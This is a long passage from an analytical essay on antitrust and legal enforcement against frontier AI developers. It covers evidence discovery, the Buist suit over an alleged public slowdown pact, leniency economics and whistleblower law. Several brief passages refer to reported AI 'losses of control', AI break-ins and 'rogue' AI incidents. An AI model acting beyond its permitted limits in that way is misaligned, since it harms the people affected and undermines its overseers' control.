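These tools work only if the records still exist. In *Epic v. Google*, the maker of the game Fortnite sued Google in 2020 over Google's app store. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and Google left that choice to employees even after the lawsuit obliged it to preserve evidence.

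Donato, who also heard *Klein*, held hearings on the deletions and found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats from the other side. He made Google pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats. At the trial later that year, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. They found for Epic on every claim, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Nobody can say how much the instruction contributed to the verdict, since Epic had plenty of other evidence.

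Under the federal rules, a judge can give such an instruction about lost electronic records only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, so carelessness isn't enough. Regulators have trouble with deletion too. The FTC has accused Amazon executives of using disappearing messages while under investigation. In 2024 the European Commission fined the fragrance company International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. That fine is small for a large company if the messages would have proved a cartel.

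The bigger gap comes earlier, because the duty to preserve evidence begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. A developer that routinely erased its test logs after 90 days, before anyone suspected misconduct, would generally break no discovery rule. If the misconduct was well hidden, people might not suspect it until years after the logs were erased.

Only a rule that applies to everyone in advance can close that gap. Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign commit to keeping safety documentation for at least ten years. Some developers also keep old models for their own reasons. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists.

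### Messages, logs and weights

| Record | US discovery | Subpoena | EU competition inspection | AI Act powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal messages | Good, as in *Klein* | Good if the company complies or a judge enforces it | Best, because officials search without warning | Weak, only by request |
| Test logs | Good once the plaintiff has a related claim | Good if the authority knows what to ask for | Fair, since officials must find them in a large system | Best, because developers must document results |
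| Weights | Possible by court order, with heavy security | Possible, but hard to use without experts | Poor | Good for running the model |

These ratings are a judgment from the rules and a handful of cases, and the last column is the least tested.

Messages are the easiest records to use. Any lawyer can read Zuckerberg's email, and it shows intent, which no test of the product could. Messages are also close to indispensable for proving secret collusion. Collecting evidence without warning helps most with messages, because an employee can delete a chat in seconds.

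Logs are harder because there are so many of them, but judges have shown that they will order AI companies to hand over large amounts of data. In a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in late 2025 to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order. Test logs should be easier to obtain in some ways than these records of ordinary use, since they raise fewer privacy problems, but an outsider still has to pick out the ones that matter.

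None of the cases above depended on model weights. Reading the weights tells an expert almost nothing about anyone's motives, but having them lets an expert run an old model under controlled conditions. In the example of the biased coding assistant, an expert could give the same 1,700 tasks to the versions from before and after a suspicious update. If the gap between cloud hosts appeared only in the later version, innocent explanations such as the competitor's smaller share of training data would look weaker. The expert would still need the training records or a message to show that somebody had wanted the change.

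Weights are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a judge is unlikely to let a competitor take a copy. American courts often protect ordinary source code by having experts read it on an offline computer in a locked room. A frontier model needs far more hardware than a single computer, so the test would probably run on the developer's own machines. The expert would need proof that the model being tested was the right one. The developer could provide this if, at release, it had recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number.

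### What the public gets to see

Plaintiffs' lawyers usually can't publish what they find. Early in a case the judge normally signs a protective order, which lets the company mark documents as confidential and restricts who may read them. Sometimes only outside lawyers and experts may read them, so even the client doesn't see the evidence. Companies agree to hand over more when they have this protection, but other victims and the authorities may learn nothing.

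Documents become more accessible once a lawyer files them with the court, because American law presumes that the public may read court records. The public learned about Project Ghostbusters this way. Filed documents can still be partly hidden, however. The first public version of the FTC's complaint against Amazon had long blacked-out passages, and readers could see most of the claims about the pricing algorithm only when the FTC released a fuller version five weeks later.

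A settlement can end the process before the most revealing evidence comes out. The *Bartz* case settled before a trial at which Anthropic's employees would have testified about the downloads. The settlement's terms are public because a judge has to approve any class-action settlement. But a single business that sues a developer over degraded service can settle in private, and protective orders commonly require it to return or destroy the documents it obtained afterwards.

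Authorities also keep evidence secret. The FTC generally has to keep evidence it subpoenas confidential unless it brings a case, and the European Commission removes business secrets from the decisions it publishes. Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control is public because he put it in his complaint. If he and OpenAI settle, the court's order will probably be public too, but the list of incidents might not be.

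## Whether private suits pursue hidden or openly declared conduct

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google over an agreement they say the companies made openly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

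The subscribers filed a stand-alone suit under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the suit alleges a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to improve their products more slowly. The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

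### An agreement made in public

The case depends on what executives said over four days:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes an essay calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities. He writes that the government could mediate talks between developers, or at least issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations |
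| 12 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond favourably in public |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or legislation |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that OpenAI has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |

The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. The complaint also doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

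So the plaintiffs noticed the conduct and suspected wrongdoing by reading the news, and they filed a complaint within six days of the essay. Discovery might still reveal what the companies discussed in the weeks before 12 September, which nobody outside them knows, just as it exposed the Snapchat programme in *Klein*.

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. The case is eleven weeks old, and judges usually take longer than that to decide whether an antitrust class action can proceed.

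The suit may fail at that stage. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, and each company might lawfully slow down for its own reasons. Lehane's statement probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it describes actual contact. But companies can work together on test methods without agreeing on how fast to develop models.

The plaintiffs' loss is also hard to see so far. Someone who pays $20 a month spent about $4 between the essay and the lawsuit. If the alleged agreement had already made the service 10% worse than it would otherwise have been, the loss would be 40 cents, or $1.20 after trebling. The claim for an injunction makes more sense this early because a plaintiff can ask a court to prevent a threatened loss. If a slowdown lasted for years, an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without it.

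### Who should decide the pace

The plaintiffs don't oppose safety rules. They accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or for an antitrust exemption, but object that the companies went ahead without either. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, argues that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful companies control its safety. American law similarly lets competitors lobby together for a rule that would benefit them all, but doesn't let them impose the same rule on their customers by private agreement.

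Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain from a slower race than a company trying to catch up. This advantage doesn't explain why three competitors welcomed the idea, though all four might benefit if rules or a slower pace kept newcomers out.

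*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents the developers' argument that capabilities have begun to outpace the work of preventing harm, and that commercial incentives make the problem worse. Suppose that delaying a model by three months for more testing would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, nearly all of it to outsiders, but would cost the developer $3 billion as customers switched to a competitor's newer model. No developer has a financial reason to delay alone, but if all of them delay together, customers have no newer model to switch to and each developer loses much less.

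An agreement among developers that leaves customers unable to switch to a better product is the kind of agreement antitrust law forbids, because those customers lose the benefit of competition. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for restraining competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public, and that only Congress could make such an exception.

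The ruling leaves room for cooperation that helps buyers. If developers agreed on a standard drug-dosing test and published their scores, hospitals could compare models more easily. An agreement not to release new medical models before June would be much harder to defend, even if the developers' motives were just as good.

### The request for an exemption

Ferguson, the FTC's chair, responded to the idea at Georgetown University three days after Amodei's essay. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He reasoned that regulation would protect established companies from new challengers, while an exemption would let them stop competing with each other. He described this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that President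 Trump would set the government's AI policy.

The administration took a similar view. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

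Yet at the end of September he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on policing themselves. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that he called it "morally" binding. Encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. If the accord ever led its signatories to agree on a pace of development, subscribers could try to sue over that too.

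Earlier in 2026, some senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued, and their complaint relies on its absence.

Critics outside government doubted that the companies needed an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less hostile in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but he also thinks existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

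The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption for AI companies that coordinate on safety. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. A third preferred to regulate frontier models directly, because the developers had shown they lack the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one.

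Several panelists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter would reassure developers who fear the Department. It would offer much less protection against a case like *Buist*, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Only Congress can take away private plaintiffs' right to sue under the antitrust statutes.

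Congress reached a compromise in a 1984 law, which it later extended to production ventures and standards bodies. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project face single instead of treble damages, and courts must weigh the project's benefits. Developers could probably use this law for shared safety research, but an agreement simply to slow down would fit it badly.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation and to steps that Anthropic could take alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five proposed principles for a law, including outside evaluators with employee-level access and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislation and unilateral steps both avoid the theory in *Buist*, because a statute would make the decision public and a company that slows down alone has made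 no agreement with anyone.

### What rivals sued over

Consumers brought *Buist*, and it is hard to see who else would have, because the best-informed rivals are all defendants. Musk's company was willing to litigate, since it had already sued OpenAI and its partners Apple and Microsoft over competition, but it would not sue over an agreement it is accused of joining.

In August 2025, xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas. They alleged that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's software, giving OpenAI users and data that competitors could not get. They also alleged that Apple held Grok back in its App Store by leaving it off lists of recommended apps and delaying its updates.

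Of these cases, this one comes closest to secret exclusion. Everyone could see that the iPhone offered ChatGPT, and xAI could see where its own app appeared. But the contract's terms and Apple's reasons for recommending some apps and not others were private. An innocent explanation was also possible, since DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had reached first place in the App Store in January 2025, the month after Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software.

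Apple argued that the deal was not exclusive and that the law does not require it to work with every chatbot. OpenAI called the suit part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. In autumn 2025 Judge Mark Pittman issued a brief order refusing to dismiss the case, without taking a position on the merits. In January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would help run a new version of Siri, which makes it harder to argue that the deal had shut every company but OpenAI out of the iPhone.

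*Musk v. OpenAI* began as a dispute over whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. In November 2024 Musk added competition claims, and added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. He alleged that OpenAI had made investors promise not to fund its rivals, and that people with seats at both Microsoft and OpenAI had allowed the two companies to share sensitive information. Investors' promises would normally be secret, but the press had reported OpenAI's request a month earlier. The overlapping board roles were public, and both people named had given them up.

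In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction because he had not met the high burden for one. She set the charity claims for trial in spring 2026 and left the competition claims for later.

Musk had strategic reasons to sue. xAI competes with OpenAI, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI countersued, calling the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business. In McAfee and colleagues' model, a rival sues over anything that takes business from it if litigation costs it little enough, and few litigants can afford lawyers as easily as Musk.

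Musk's case nevertheless brought out evidence that no customer or official had seen. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified that he had written a 52-page memo for its board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The court also released private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, considered turning the charity into a business. These documents are informative whatever Musk's motives were, but they mostly concerned the charity claims, so they are weak evidence that rivals' competition suits expose hidden misconduct.

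A consumer case about advertising falls between hidden and openly declared conduct. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge narrowed a proposed class action over how much use Anthropic promised buyers of its most expensive Claude plans, but let it continue because the advertising was plausibly misleading. Buyers could read the advertisement and then run into the usage limit themselves.

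| Case | What outsiders could already see | What the defendants allegedly hid | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Buist v. Anthropic* | Executives' statements | Nothing that the claim needs | Filed September 2026 |
| *xAI v. Apple and OpenAI* | ChatGPT on the iPhone, App Store lists | Contract terms, reasons for the lists | Survived a motion to dismiss in 2025 |
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, competition claims | Board roles, press reports about investors | The promises themselves, shared information | Early injunction refused in 2025, claims postponed |
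| Claude advertising case | Advertisements, usage limits | How the limits compared with the promise | Narrowed but proceeding, November 2026 |

*Buist* is an extreme case, but the other three also began with something visible. None of the four began when a competitor's engineers detected a change in a model. Four cases that happened to attract attention can't show what private plaintiffs do in general. Davis and Lande credit private lawyers with uncovering about 25 of 60 violations, which shows that they sometimes search successfully, though most of those lawyers did not have to look inside a technical system.

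Financial incentives also favor suits over openly declared conduct. Suppose a law firm would earn a $20 million fee for winning either of two cases, each costing $3 million to litigate. The first concerns a public agreement and has a 20% chance of success, so the firm expects to make $1 million. The second concerns a hidden violation that the firm would have a 50% chance of proving once found. If finding it means checking twenty leads at $500,000 each, the firm expects to lose $3 million, so it takes the first case despite the lower chance of winning.

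### What authorities choose

Public authorities have also started with events that were already public. California's attorney general opened his formal inquiry after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and the FTC confirmed its own inquiry during a public backlash over AI incidents. Two days earlier, FTC Chairman Ferguson had warned that the people behind "rogue" AI would be held accountable, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*.

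Officials don't collect a fee, but a case about a famous hack brings them attention that a case about an obscure ranking system would not. California's attorney general is elected. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, believes its chair now answers to the president. She told ABC News that people should take reports of the FTC's investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but Ferguson's remark about who sets AI policy gives her view some support.

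Politics could affect which secrets an authority looks for. An administration that wants rapid AI development has a political reason to pursue an agreement between developers to slow down. It has less reason to search for an agreement to hide bad test results, because exposing them might strengthen the case for the regulation it opposes.

Public authorities can choose to pursue hidden conduct. The FTC investigated Amazon for four years before suing, and it described a secret pricing algorithm that shoppers had not complained about by name. A legislature can also pay an agency to check companies that nobody suspects, which the law firm in the example could not afford to do. So far, though, the best-known actions by public authorities against frontier developers have followed incidents that the developers had already disclosed.

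## How public and private enforcement affect each other

Competition authorities would miss most secret agreements if they waited for public incidents, so they also rely on leniency. The first cartel member to confess usually escapes its whole fine, and later ones get smaller reductions or nothing. But customers can still sue a company that has confessed, so private suits may discourage the confessions that public enforcement depends on.

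### The race to confess

Suppose two AI developers have secretly agreed on prices, and each would earn another $30 million if the agreement continued. The authority has a 20% chance of catching them unaided, and would then fine each $100 million. The first to confess pays no fine. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of getting there first. One developer's expected result is then:

| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
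| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays silent | Gains $10 million | Loses $100 million |
| It confesses | $0 | Loses $50 million |

Both developers do better by staying silent if they trust each other. But a developer should confess if it sees more than a one in six chance that the other will, because coming second is so much worse. The real stakes can be larger. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* notes that the company that revealed a European cartel in car starter batteries avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion.

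Now suppose each developer has overcharged its customers by $60 million, and they sue successfully whenever the cartel comes to light. A developer that expects its partner to confess will owe these damages anyway, so they don't affect its choice. A developer whose partner is loyal loses $60 million by confessing, while silence costs it only $2 million on average. Damages thus mostly discourage the first confession, as this table shows:

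| Rule on damages | Confessing pays if the chance that the other will confess is above |
| --- | --- |
| No private suits | 17% |
| Both developers pay single damages | 54% |
| Both pay treble damages | 75% |
| Treble damages, but single for the developer with immunity | 24% |

Higher damages also make cartels less attractive to join, so fewer confessions could simply mean fewer cartels.

*The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) gives further reasons why a company that confesses to a cartel is an easy target for damages claims. The company has little reason to appeal, so the authority's decision becomes final against it before it becomes final against the other members. Victims can then collect everyone's share from it, under the usual rule that each cartel member is liable for the whole loss. They may also ask for its confession, which can describe its internal discussions and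 pricing strategy.

### Why companies confess less often

In a paper for the OECD, Lapenta found that leniency applications in the organization's mostly rich member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. OECD figures for a wider group of countries, excluding the United States, show a 46% drop in 2020 alone, a 58% rise in 2023 and a 20% fall in 2024. Compounding the annual changes puts applications in 2024 about 37% below 2015. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016.

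Some authorities find few cartels without leniency applications. In a 2017 survey that Lapenta cites, leniency accounted for around half of the cartel cases in Canada, Germany, South Korea and New Zealand, and 80% in the EU. All three British cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three began with a leniency application, according to A&O Shearman. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes only 11% of 2025 enforcement actions worldwide to leniency, compared with 32% to complaints and 25% to authorities' own initiative, and gives no known origin for 29%. The leniency share is probably low partly because the count seems to include cases against single companies, which have no cartel to confess.

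The pandemic explains some of the decline, because authorities couldn't search offices and cartel members had less to fear. But Lapenta reports that applications were already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015.

A more hopeful explanation is that leniency has deterred cartels. Miller (2009) found that cartel discoveries jumped when the US Justice Department improved its leniency programme, then fell back to their earlier level. Successful deterrence would produce this pattern, but so would cartels getting better at hiding. Lapenta doubts the deterrence explanation because estimates of the share of cartels that go undetected have stayed high.

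The confessions that leniency attracts may also have made it less effective. Harrington and Chang modelled an authority whose staff are so busy with confessions that they stop looking for other cartels. In the example without private suits, if the authority's chance of catching the developers unaided fell from 20% to 10%, a developer would confess only if it thought the chance of betrayal was at least 29%, up from 17%.

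The evidence against private damages is weaker than the payoff example might suggest. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently introduced new damages rules. Applications fell in most of them afterwards, but in some the decline began before the rules changed. The United States had a similar decline without changing its rules.

Bodnar and colleagues tested the effect of private claims in a laboratory experiment where groups of three sellers could fix prices and then apply for leniency. When private claims were possible, the sellers applied less often and their cartels lasted longer, though the drop in applications was not statistically significant. The experiment also left out much of what a real company would consider, such as the years of litigation that follow.

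Nearly all of this research concerns follow-on suits. Stand-alone suits could have the opposite effect, because they make silence riskier. If they raised the chance of discovery in the single-damages example from 20% to 40%, the required chance of betrayal would fall from 54% to 34%. Lapenta also lists fear of prison, complicated cartels, and the cost of applying in many countries at once, and concludes that no single cause fully explains the decline.

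### Protecting the company that confesses

Legislators have tried to preserve the incentive to confess without abolishing private claims. Under the EU Damages Directive, judges may not order anyone to disclose a leniency statement. This protection doesn't cover emails and other records that existed before the investigation. A company with immunity must compensate its own direct and indirect customers, but it owes other victims only what the rest of the cartel can't pay.

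In the United States, the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) lets a successful leniency applicant pay only single damages on its own sales if it cooperates with the plaintiffs. The other cartel members still owe treble damages on the whole cartel's sales. The plaintiffs give up some money in exchange for documents and witnesses that could help them win the rest. As the last row of the damages table shows, this can give each member a reason to confess before the others do, because only the first gets the discount.

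There is little evidence that these protections work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that leniency applications had barely changed in number after ACPERA. But more of the successful applicants reported cartels that the Justice Department hadn't known about, and such confessions matter most for hidden misconduct. American applications later declined despite ACPERA, though they might have fallen further without it.

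### From the Google Shopping decision to damages

Public enforcement can also make private suits much easier. In the United States, facts that the government establishes in a final verdict carry over into later private cases (Waller, 2019, *In Praise of Private Antitrust Litigation*). A settlement before any testimony doesn't have this effect, so the Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage gives tenants no finding to rely on.

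In the EU, a national court can't contradict a European Commission decision on the same conduct. The Google Shopping case shows how much this helps private claimants. Foundem, a small British price-comparison company, saw its Google rankings collapse in 2006 but couldn't see the algorithms responsible. It complained to the Commission in 2009, and in 2017 the Commission found that these algorithms demoted rival comparison services but not Google's own.

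Idealo, a large German price-comparison company, sued Google in Berlin in April 2019. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v. Idealo*, it first asked for about €500 million and raised this to more than €3.3 billion after the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in 2024. Producto, which runs a German product-review site, asked for €290 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Ordered to Pay €573 Million in German Shopping Suits* (2025) reports. The Berlin court ruled on both claims on the same day, and other countries' courts have since made awards too:

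| Company | Abuse began | Judgment | Award, with interest | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idealo | 2008 | Berlin, 13 November 2025 | €465 million | Both sides appealed |
| Producto | 2008 | Berlin, 13 November 2025 | €107 million | Under appeal |
| PriceRunner | 2008 in the UK, 2013 in Sweden and Denmark | Stockholm, 1 July 2026 | About €1.74 billion | Google appealed |
| Heureka | 2013 | Prague, August 2026 | CZK 423 million (about €17 million) | Google paid |

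*Google pays damages to Czech price comparison site Heureka* (Prague Daily News, 2026) reports that the payment ended the dispute between the two companies. PriceRunner may wait much longer for damages, because Google has asked the appeals court to dismiss PriceRunner's whole claim, according to Gräsberg's *Google överklagar domen om skadestånd till Pricerunner* (2026).

A Paris court also awarded €51.5 million to Twenga, another comparison site, in November 2025. If all five awards survive, Google will owe nearly as much in damages as its €2.4 billion fine. More claims may follow. Kelkoo, which is suing Google in London, argues that a recent €460 million fine under the EU's digital markets rules supports its case, according to Law360's *Kelkoo Says Google's EU Fine Supports UK Damages Claim*.

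But the Commission's finding covered only the years up to 2017, when Google began letting rivals buy places in its shopping box. The Berlin court had to decide for itself whether this had ended the abuse, and it found that the abuse had continued until the end of 2023. EU law presumes that a cartel causes harm, but not that abuse by a single dominant company does, so Idealo also had to prove that it had lost money. After so many years, there was no undistorted market to compare with, so the judges took Idealo's traffic from the year before the abuse and assumed it would have grown as fast as German online shopping. They awarded Idealo 14% of what it had asked for.

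PriceRunner had similar trouble in Stockholm. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*, it had to prove every element of the abuse after September 2017. Google declined to produce its own traffic figures, so the evidence included independent studies. The Patent and Market Court's *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026) says part of the claim was filed too late. Because PriceRunner won only a fraction of what it sought, it had to pay about €7.5 million towards Google's legal costs.

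Some plaintiffs recover nothing even when a regulator has found misconduct. In 2017 a Swedish appeals court dismissed a SEK 708 million claim by the telecoms company Tele2 against its competitor Telia. The competition authority had already established Telia's abuse, but Tele2 couldn't prove any loss.

A cloud company that suspected a coding assistant of steering customers elsewhere could do what the shopping sites did. It would notice the lost sign-ups, the authority would obtain the training records, and the company would then sue for its losses. Idealo was still in business when a court awarded it damages nearly 18 years after the abuse began, though it must win on appeal to collect them. A start-up shut out of an AI market might fail long before the authority reached its decision.

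### When private suits change the law for everyone

Private suits can also weaken public enforcement by prompting judges to narrow the law. Lancieri examined all 474 antitrust decisions that the US Supreme Court made over 130 years. He found that almost every decision that significantly changed the law after the mid-1970s came in a private case. His explanation has four steps:

1. Treble damages attract many private suits, and some of them rest on weak theories of harm.
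2. Judges who see too many such suits become hostile and adopt rules that make antitrust cases harder to win.
3. Most of these rules also apply when the government sues.
4. Authorities adjust their guidelines and bring fewer ambitious cases.

Because he also sees private suits as insurance against politically weakened authorities, he would let more people sue and keep treble damages, but retain strict early tests to remove weak claims. He also proposes "antitrust super-complainants". In Britain's existing version, approved consumer groups can file complaints that a regulator must answer within 90 days.

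Lancieri's count is better evidence of how the law changed than of why. Waller points out that criminal cartel cases and mergers rarely reach the Supreme Court, so private suits make up nearly all of its substantive antitrust work. Most major changes would therefore have come in private cases even if the justices had not been hostile to private suits. But the third step matters whatever the justices' motives were. The *Trinko* ruling on dealing with rivals came in a private case, but it would also hinder an FTC case over a model that secretly disfavoured a competitor.

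*Buist* could have a similar effect. If the judges dismissed it with a broad ruling on when executives' statements amount to an agreement, the Justice Department would have to work around that ruling in a later case about a secret pact.

Lancieri's compromise would keep the obstacle that *Twombly* creates for complaints about hidden misconduct. A super-complainant, such as a consumer group, might help if the authority had to use its own powers to investigate. The group could then report a suspicious pattern without having to prove its cause.

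### Paying and protecting insiders

An employee who knows about a violation can provide evidence for both public enforcement and private suits. In July 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service began offering rewards for reports of antitrust crimes. An informant can receive up to 30% of the fine if it exceeds $1 million. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the first award, of $1 million, came in January 2026 after a bid-rigging case against an online used-car auction platform. One award is little evidence of how well the programme works.

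Rewards could make leniency more effective. Suppose five employees at the two price-fixing developers know about the agreement, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of discovery would rise from 20% with the authority's efforts alone to about 38%. Without private damages, each developer would then lose $8 million on average by staying silent, so confessing would pay even if it fully trusted its partner not to confess. With damages, the possibility of reports would make confessing more attractive, but might not be enough to induce it.

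Rewards may also lead employees to bypass their company's compliance staff, so that managers learn of the cartel too late to be the first to apply for immunity. This is a much bigger problem for the company than for the authority, which gets the information either way.

The Antitrust Division's whistleblower programme covers crimes such as price-fixing and bid-rigging that affect the Postal Service. A developer's employee could probably use it to report secret collusion if the Postal Service bought the affected service. It would not cover an engineer who found that a dosing test was missing.

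California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them for reporting. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain colleagues. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

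The hospital model's dosing errors would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which limits the term to a few kinds of very serious incident. An engineer who reported them would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators, and OpenAI allegedly fired three safety employees for such disclosures.

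The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025 that lets informants answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But the AI Office pays no reward, so an employee with valuable shares in the developer still has a financial reason to keep quiet.

### Leniency with no partner to betray

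A developer acting alone to hide a failed test can simply compare the cost of reporting itself with the risk of discovery. If discovery would cost it a $500 million fine and $100 million in damages to patients, and has a 10% chance of happening, staying silent would cost $60 million on average. Reporting itself would cost $100 million in damages even with full immunity from the fine, so the developer would keep quiet.

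If rewards for employees raised the chance of discovery to 40%, silence would cost the developer $240 million on average, and full immunity would be worth taking. A 50% discount on the fine would not be enough, because the developer would still pay $350 million. The authority would have to waive at least 72% of the fine. Employees and outside testers who know about the failed test can take the place of the cartel partner if they have a reason to report it and a safe way to do so.

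Immunity is harder to justify for an AI developer than for a cartel member. When one cartel member goes free, the authority can still punish the others, but if a lone developer gets immunity, there might be nobody left to fine. The developer could sell an unsafe model for a year and confess only when an employee seemed likely to talk. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which faces a similar problem, waives much of the penalty for companies that promptly report their own violations and fix them, but it can still take back what they gained by breaking the rules. Its policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

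Private suits usually conflict with leniency, but in cases about safety they could make it easier to accept. If patients could still recover their losses, an authority could waive the fine without letting the developer off entirely. The damages would have to be low enough for confession to remain worthwhile, and product liability law has no equivalent of ACPERA, which can limit the damages a company owes after confessing to an antitrust violation.

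Leniency probably works better for accidents than for deliberate concealment. American pilots can avoid penalties for many unintentional violations if they report them to a confidential safety programme within ten days. The AI break-ins of 2026 resemble these violations more than the suppressed dosing result does. California's suit against OpenAI draws partly on incidents that the company had disclosed, so other developers may disclose less unless the law treats a company that reports an incident better than one that waits for someone else to find it.

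## Who can sue over unsafe AI under present law

Even if the hospital model's developer confesses to hiding the failed dosing test, or an engineer exposes it, somebody needs a legal right to act on the information. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI, but only their attorneys general can sue for the main penalties. Patients, customers and rival developers must rely on older laws, most of which require a particular kind of loss.

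### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026).

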